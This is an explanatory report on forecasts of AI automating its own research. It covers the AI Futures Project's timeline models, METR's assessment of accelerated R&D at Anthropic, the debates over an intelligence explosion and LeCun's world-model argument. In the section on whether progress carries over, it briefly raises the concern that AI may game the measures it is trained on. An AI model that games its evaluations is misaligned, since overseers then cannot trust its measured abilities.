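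In the model, once AI has taken over the coding, further progress depends mainly on its research taste, or how well it chooses experiments. An AI whose taste matches that of the best human researcher is called a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the median settings of December 2025, and with better taste as the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations each doubling was faster than the one before. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, trusts this part of the model less than the part that estimates when the AC will arrive.

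Nobody knows the right value for most of these quantities, so the group runs the model many times, drawing each value from a range. The resulting arrival dates give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Some ranges come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each forecaster then adjusts the result. In December 2025, for example, Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors in the model and for shortages of training data.

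METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a simpler version of the larger model by one of METR's researchers, and finds that the larger model's conclusions hold up fairly well when it is simplified. The simpler model's date depends most on how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns and how quickly rising effective compute automates real tasks, so two models that share assumptions about these rates can agree and both be wrong.

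### The uplift calculation

In August 2026 the group gave most weight to a different trend, coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's work, so engineers with an uplift of 2x finish in half the time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer coding uplift to time horizons because they find it easier to say what uplift an AC would provide. They also published a version simple enough to work by hand.

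An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is uplift minus one. If it doubles every d months from a present uplift of u₀, then after t months

uplift = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an AC. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months from mid-August 2026, or May 2028.

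The doubling time matters a great deal:

| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Months until 20x | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |

The starting point also matters. With a five-month doubling time, a present uplift of 4x brings the date forward to September 2027, while 1.2x delays it to May 2029. The level required for an AC matters less. It is 32x in the median case of the group's full model, but using that figure adds less than four months because uplift is by then growing by large amounts every month.

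The evidence for the doubling time is thin. In two surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one went from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. The two surveys also aren't directly comparable, because the first figure is a median among 30 people selected for heavy use of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean.

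Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but the forecasters point out that a constant bias would not change the growth rate. If everyone always reported twice the true gain, the doubling time would be the same, but the estimate of the present gain would be too high. Halving that estimate adds one doubling, or five months, to the forecast. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, the low end of a METR study of developers, as roughly the lowest plausible value. With his other estimates unchanged, that would put the AC in spring 2030.

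The group's third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and the index was rising about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year, and guessed what the leading developer's revenue would be when it built an AC.

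All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is some evidence, because time horizons, employee surveys and sales figures are different kinds of data. But the same three people chose the uncertain values for all three methods, and the methods share assumptions about how effective compute will grow. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift settings.

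### How the forecasts moved

The table gives each forecaster's median date for an AC, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets where the group published them. The April 2025 entries are for related milestones.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for AGI | 2030, for a superhuman coder | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 (mid-2027 to 2085) | – |
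| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

A superhuman coder has to meet a somewhat higher standard than an AC. It has to match a company in which every programmer is as good as the company's best, works 30 times faster, and is available in 30 copies.

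The delay in 2025 came mostly from changes to the model rather than from a slowdown in AI itself. With median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder at the end of 2031, five years later than the faster-than-exponential version of the old one. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research and contained a bug that exaggerated early speedups. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, accounting for the computing power needed to run experiments added another, and revised estimates of other quantities made up the rest.

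New measurements played a larger part in the move back. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an AC would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

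By August the three forecasters nearly agreed on how soon an AC could arrive, with 10th percentiles between January and June 2027, but they disagreed far more about how late it could arrive, with 90th percentiles from 2030 to 2070. Kokotajlo's median was earlier than the simple calculation's May 2028 because he also drew on the full model, in which automation speeds up further progress. These forecasts all came before the group's November prediction of an SAR in 2027.

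### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* offers another way to estimate a date. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, with figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power that people could later check. In 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding and then builds superintelligence. If real events follow the same course at a steady fraction of the speed, Kokotajlo and colleagues can stretch the scenario's calendar to get a new forecast.

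In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, the scenario would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. After they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, that period became mid-2028 to mid-2030. They raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July and to a range of 70–90% in August. At 75%, an automated coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

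A single percentage combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the scenario predicted that AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%. The percentage also depends on the averaging method, since averaging within categories first gave 58–66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

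Uplift, the quantity that matters most for an intelligence explosion, was well behind the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to a starting estimate that was too high, because it wrote the scenario before METR published its first controlled study of developers. It now estimates that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the start of that year. In the scenario, China also merges its AI companies' efforts in mid-2026, but the project saw no sign of this.

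The grade is useful evidence that the scenario was not wildly wrong about its first year or so. It is weaker evidence about the intelligence explosion, because all the predictions graded so far cover the period before AI takes over research in the scenario.

### Can the trend support a forecast?

In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, published a detailed attack on the curve fitting behind *AI 2027*. In one version of that model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

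d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether AI starts with a horizon of 15 minutes or 15 seconds. The forecast therefore depends far more on the assumed shape of the curve than on how capable AI already is. titotal also found that a graph the group had publicized did not match its model.

The authors conceded the error in the graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo later found that real 80% horizons had grown 66% as fast as on the faulty graph, but 104% as fast as in a central trajectory from the model itself. They still defend a curve that bends upwards because they expect AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. That argument supports some acceleration at some point, but not necessarily in the next few years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that switching to a plain exponential while keeping his other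 settings delayed his AC date by five years, to 2034. Also using the recent four-month doubling time brought it forward to 2030.

METR has also struggled to make its tests hard enough for the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite took people eight hours or longer, and when a model fails very few tasks, a handful of results determines its score. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). METR also added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)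 describes their lengths as estimates, so the working-week figure rests on less direct evidence than the shorter horizons of 2025.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with allowances for uncertain human times and for people who failed the tasks. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If that time is 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves the forecast date by just over four months. The doubling time could be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the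 data to test this.

The tasks are a narrow sample of work. Almost all come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the graph as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR agrees that the graph doesn't show this, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels.

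An AC only has to write software, so the narrow sample is less of a problem for that milestone, but horizons also vary widely between types of software task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times as long as on METR's suite for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but only a third to half as long for typical internal tasks at AI companies. If the gap for internal tasks stays constant, it delays the forecast by about four to six months, and it does not currently seem to be growing quickly.

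The problem is more serious for an SAR, which needs research taste, meaning good judgement about what to research. In one of METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extends the coding trend to an SAR has to assume that research taste will improve at a similar rate, or estimate it separately, as the AI Futures Project does.

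Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would leave open what horizon an AC requires. Kokotajlo has wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Starting from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about three hours in April 2026, a steady four-month doubling time gives these dates:

| 80% horizon required | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
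| One month of work (167 hours) | 5.8 | March 2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | May 2029 |
| 100 years of work (200,000 hours) | 16 | August 2031 |

The longest requirement is 1,200 times the shortest, but the dates are less than three and a half years apart. When the trend is a fast exponential, people can disagree widely about the threshold and still predict dates for an AC that are only a few years apart. If the doubling time returned to its long-run average of about six and a half months, the gap between the dates would widen to about five and a half years.

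*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about the scale, which is that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius are for temperature. Going from one hour to two and going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 both count as one doubling, but they may not be equal improvements. Progress can therefore look exponential on one measure and steady on another. A forecaster can partly avoid the problem by predicting only when a particular measure will reach a particular value, but then needs a reason to think that an AC arrives at that value. The August switch to uplift helps because a company's choice between its engineers and its AI tools depends directly on how much work each can do, but uplift is much harder to measure than success on a fixed set of tasks.

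## Is AI speeding up AI research enough to bring superintelligence soon?

AI is probably making research at Anthropic considerably faster. Whether this leads to superintelligence soon depends on whether the speed-up compounds or fades as new ideas get harder to find. The best public evidence is an assessment METR published on 5 November 2026, which led several forecasters to move their predicted dates at least a year earlier.

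### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The modern version of Good's argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next.
2. A company can run many copies of this AI, so its research labour grows much faster than it could by hiring people.
3. The extra labour finds better algorithms. These make the next AI more capable and let the company run more copies on the same chips.
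4. The new copies do still more research, and each round takes less time than the one before.

The first three steps could happen without the fourth. Researchers find the easier ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

A simple model makes this condition exact. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all of its research. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of past research doubles. If more efficient software provides proportionally more research labour, each doubling of software efficiency takes

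2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. The table shows how long a 32-fold gain (five doublings) would take if the first doubling took six months.

| r | Length of each doubling | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% of the one before | 17 months |
| 1 | Same as the one before | 30 months |
| 0.5 | Twice the one before | 15½ years |

An explosion therefore requires r to be above 1. In the last row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. The threshold is higher if experiments also need chips. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling labour alone raises research output by only about 41%, and r has to be above 2 unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

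Forecasters call an explosion that needs no additional chips a software-only singularity.

### What METR found at Anthropic

A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

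The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

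Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the test tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make its later progress look more exceptional than it was.

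Anthropic's unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The models released internally to staff since then continued the faster trend. Even the lower estimates of the speed-up would have surprised some specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

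METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff disagreed on the figure.

One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Bot Mutiny reports that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". The acceleration therefore came mostly from people working with AI, while the argument for an intelligence explosion is about what happens once AI can do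 the research without them.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could disclose where redactions affected its conclusions, but not what was redacted. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r. Readers can compare the 1.9 figure with public benchmark scores, but the 80% figure depends almost entirely on METR's judgement.

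METR disclosed one possible conflict of interest. A member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

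In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

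Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. Whether it has depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's average rate over 19 months, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic ever sustained a faster rate than that average, during those 19 months or earlier, a doubling by METR's measure would fall short of the threshold.

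### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the labour

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, argues that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Her calculation starts with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs.

Suppose effective compute used to grow by ten units a year on a logarithmic scale, with five units from software and five from training compute. If total growth doubles to 20 and training compute still contributes five, software has to contribute 15, or three times as much as before. More generally, if software used to supply a share s of progress and total progress is now a times as fast, software progress must be faster by a factor of

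1 + (a − 1)/s

When total progress doubles, this factor is 3 if software supplied half of past progress and 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds.

The next step is from software progress to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a standard economic formula (a Cobb–Douglas function) in which labour and experiment compute count about equally:

software progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

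If experiment compute is no higher than it would otherwise have been, the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up in software progress. Software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast therefore requires 6 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it, and gets 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The same method gives these results for other speed-ups:

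| Total progress | Software progress | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (METR, all developers) | 1.6–1.8x | 2.6–3.2x |
| 1.7x | 2.1–2.4x | 4.2–5.8x |
| 2x | 2.5–3x | 6.3–9x |
| 3x | 4–5x | 16–25x |

These figures apply at the start of an acceleration. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore suggests that the uplift to labour is now about 10x, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower. A 10x uplift is like giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes, which achieves more than a team ten times the size because large teams lose time to coordination.

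Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12x on average, by voting with emoji in informal Slack polls. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The similarity to Cotra's 10x only mildly supports her calculation, since her uncertainty range includes much lower figures.

The calculation also assumes that Anthropic did not give its researchers extra computing power as AI made them more productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had a strong incentive to do so. Using a formula of Greenblatt's, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, suppose both rise by a factor of K. Software progress then rises by

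K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Making software progress three times as fast would then take only three times the labour, rather than nine. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. Giving labour 55% of METR's 80% produces a similar figure, 44%. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but this doesn't rule out Tadepalli's conclusion, because training the final model and testing ideas for it are separate uses of chips.

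Tadepalli's argument is weaker if Anthropic could not get enough chips or would not take them from training and paying customers. If Anthropic raised experiment compute by less than K, the labour uplift would be between three and nine. Even then, Anthropic's present speed would depend partly on extra chips, and an acceleration that needs more chips each year can't continue as a software-only singularity.

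### The November forecast

The AI Futures Project published its revised forecast five days after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI. That put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the estimated chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November was less than 4%, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

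All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. The group used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
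| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, and some on its employees' opinions of their own productivity. An error in METR's estimate would especially affect the research-taste method and the full model.

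The February date is the least secure. It comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model, and these usually assume that AI already has unusually good research taste. When events are this unlikely under a model, its settings or its structure may be wrong. Keeping only the runs that match what happened corrects the settings but not the structure. The forecasters reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong. When they instead kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, they got later dates.

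The TED-AI forecast requires more than an SAR, because the acceleration must continue after AI takes over research and must produce AI that excels at nearly everything else. METR's evidence can't show that this would happen, because it comes from a period when people still led the research.

### Will experiments become the bottleneck?

Suppose a researcher takes one day to write an experiment, which then runs for three days. If AI made the writing instant, the whole process would take three days instead of four, a speed-up of only a third. Anthropic's researchers can partly avoid this problem by running many experiments at once, but then they need more chips. Better research taste would help more, because an AI that chose its experiments well could learn as much from fewer of them.

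*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This gives some support to forecasts of an SAR in 2027, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding is weaker evidence about later years, when AI labour may have grown far more than the supply of chips for experiments.

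The formula in Cotra's calculation sets no upper limit on the progress that extra labour can bring. A hundred times the labour always gives ten times the software progress, however scarce the chips are. If more ideas eventually become useless without more experiments, the formula overestimates what a large AI workforce could achieve. But it would also underestimate how much labour Anthropic needed to reach its present speed, so a sceptic who takes this view has to accept either that AI is already helping enormously or that something else explains the acceleration.

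### Does progress on well-specified tasks carry over?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks that mostly have clear answers. METR says it is uncertain how closely these scores track broader real-world abilities, and Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on many of the tests. If the gains are limited to such tasks, doubling their speed might sooner produce AI that excels at programming and mathematics without bringing TED-AI any closer.

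Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that AI research is one of the fields where progress is easy to measure. In pretraining, for example, researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen. They could also test how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Better learning methods are often useful well beyond the task they were developed for. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. An AI that was narrowly good at AI research could therefore produce successors that were good at many other things.

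Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure that AI can't game and collecting the data to train on. METR's November tests support her first point, since none of the evaluations that models designed were useful to METR's staff. Patel has some evidence on the second point from a study he commissioned of public pretraining methods from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did. Most improvements in the data came from filtering it and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without being experts in law or medicine.

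This is a good answer for pretraining, but reinforcement learning also needs tasks and a way to score the answers. Someone training an AI to manage a hospital has to decide what counts as managing it well, and may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. A shortage of suitable data is most likely to limit AI in this kind of work. Patel's best reply is that faster AI research could lead to methods that need much less data, but nobody has yet shown that this will happen soon.

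### How reliable are staff surveys?

In May, METR (2026) found that the employee survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also miscounted a missing response as a negative one. The company had used the survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, so poor surveys can understate AI's contribution as well as exaggerate it.

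Later surveys are open to similar criticism. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its employees four times as productive, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the employees had been given and how long they had spent answering it. An employee who finishes coding four times as fast may still wait just as long for results.

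METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from test scores, so it doesn't have this weakness. Self-reports are more of a problem for the forecast of an SAR in mid-2028, which extrapolates from the uplift that employees report.

### Can one company's figures support a general conclusion?

An intelligence explosion has to start at only one company, so acceleration at Anthropic would matter even if its competitors had not sped up. The bigger concern is that the difference between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers may mean Anthropic's trend is misleading. METR considered two explanations for the difference, according to Bot Mutiny. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with their scores less informative.

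If the true figure is closer to 1.4, Cotra's method implies an initial labour uplift of about three rather than six to nine. AI would still be very useful for research, but the case for an SAR in 2027 would lose much of its new evidence. Similar assessments at other companies would help to settle this, particularly if METR could publish monthly rates. A single average since October 2025 can't show whether research is still accelerating or has settled at a faster pace.

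### Erdil's case for slower change

In the November debate with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, named the software-only singularity as his main disagreement with people who expect superintelligence soon (transcript in Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In this scenario, AI has a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from what it generates itself, and learns to use them ever more efficiently. For an explosion, efficiency has to improve by many orders of magnitude before the loop stops producing gains, compressing perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

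Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal speed, far beyond anything METR has measured. By Cotra's method, it would require roughly 900 to 1,500 times as much research labour if training compute and experiment compute kept growing as before, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. She estimates the present uplift at about 10 times. Human researchers could never make up the difference, so the explosion requires enormous numbers of AIs that can do the research unaided.

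Kokotajlo replies that such AI is close. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Progress will then probably accelerate greatly, in his view, and he expects today's weaknesses, such as the need for so much training data, to disappear fairly quickly. The fixed supply of data that Erdil describes would then matter less, because AI would learn more from each example.

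Full automation would provide the labour, but it would not by itself make r high enough. Erdil's probability is easier to defend on this point, because METR's figures show that research has become faster but not how quickly the returns diminish. Still, his 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 is large, and it offers little reassurance to anyone who expects decades of gradual change. Patel was surprised by how much the two men agreed on.

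For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

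## Can a model trained mostly on text learn how the physical world works?

Models trained mostly on text learn a good deal about the physical world. Researchers have found an accurate street map inside a small transformer trained only on lists of turns. Acting on such knowledge in unfamiliar conditions is much harder. In tests published in October 2026, the best robot systems failed at simple tasks between a third and half of the time.

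Yann LeCun thinks LLMs will never learn how the physical world works. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative and has raised a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He therefore stands to gain financially if LLMs fall short, much as Altman does if they succeed.

### LeCun's case

LeCun made his case most fully in a September 2026 keynote to computer vision researchers, which 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reproduces. AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win mathematics olympiads, he said, but nobody has built a general-purpose household robot. A ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher almost without instruction. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while developers have billions of hours of driving data and still can't make a car that drives itself everywhere. Chess is easy for computers and everyday physical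 skills are hard, a pattern known since the 1980s as Moravec's paradox.

Yann LeCun argues that language is unusually easy to predict. In Seoul in October, he said LLMs do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the real world is far less predictable (IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)). He wants AI to have a world model, which he describes in Fortune (2026) as letting an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

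### All the text online against four years of seeing

LeCun supports this with a calculation that he has repeated for years, most recently in an interview reported by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens, at roughly three bytes each:

30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 9 × 10¹³ bytes, or 90 terabytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, gives LeCun's estimate that each fibre carries about one byte a second. Two eyes therefore send the brain 2 megabytes a second:

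16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 115 terabytes

A person would need about 400,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, but a small child has already taken in slightly more data through sight. Yann LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The text used to train the model and the visual data the child takes in contain almost the same number of bytes, so the quantity of data can't explain why the child understands the physical world better. LeCun also needs to show that what the child sees teaches things that text does not. That is plausible for skills like judging how hard to grip an egg, which people rarely put into words, but counting bytes doesn't show it.

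Bytes are also a poor measure of information. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 12,000 novels. The retina removes some repetition, since it has 60 to 100 million light-sensitive cells and only a million fibres leading out, but one second of a child's view still looks much like the next. Some of this repetition is useful, since babies take about nine months to learn that unsupported objects fall and presumably need to see many things fall first.

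Text, by contrast, has the advantage of containing conclusions that took people a very long time to reach. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from retinal images to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. He was criticizing deep learning, in which he has seen no comparable process of forming concepts. But an LLM can get the equations from a small amount of training text, while no four-year-old has worked them out from what they see.

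People born blind reach normal intelligence without any of the 115 terabytes of visual data, so a learner can manage without most of the data in LeCun's calculation. Their example doesn't show that text would be enough, because they still touch things, hear them and move among them.

Finally, few leading models now learn from text alone. Developers also train them on images and video, and use reinforcement learning in simulated environments. LeCun's calculation is a reasonable argument against the text-only models of 2020, but to criticize those of 2026 he has to argue that they learn badly from images and video.

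### Do transformers build world models?

If predicting a sequence forces a network to model whatever produced it, text might teach more about the world than LeCun allows. In an early test in 2022, researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a probe, a simple program that reads a network's internal numbers, to work out which discs were on which squares, and it could. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the transformer's predicted moves changed to match, which showed that it had learned to keep track of the board.

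Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a more discouraging result with taxi routes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on sequences of turns through Manhattan, and the most accurate one made legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map they reconstructed from its routes included physically impossible streets. The model's performance also fell sharply when they forced it to take detours. Sceptics could reasonably conclude that it had learned to produce plausible directions without learning the city's layout.

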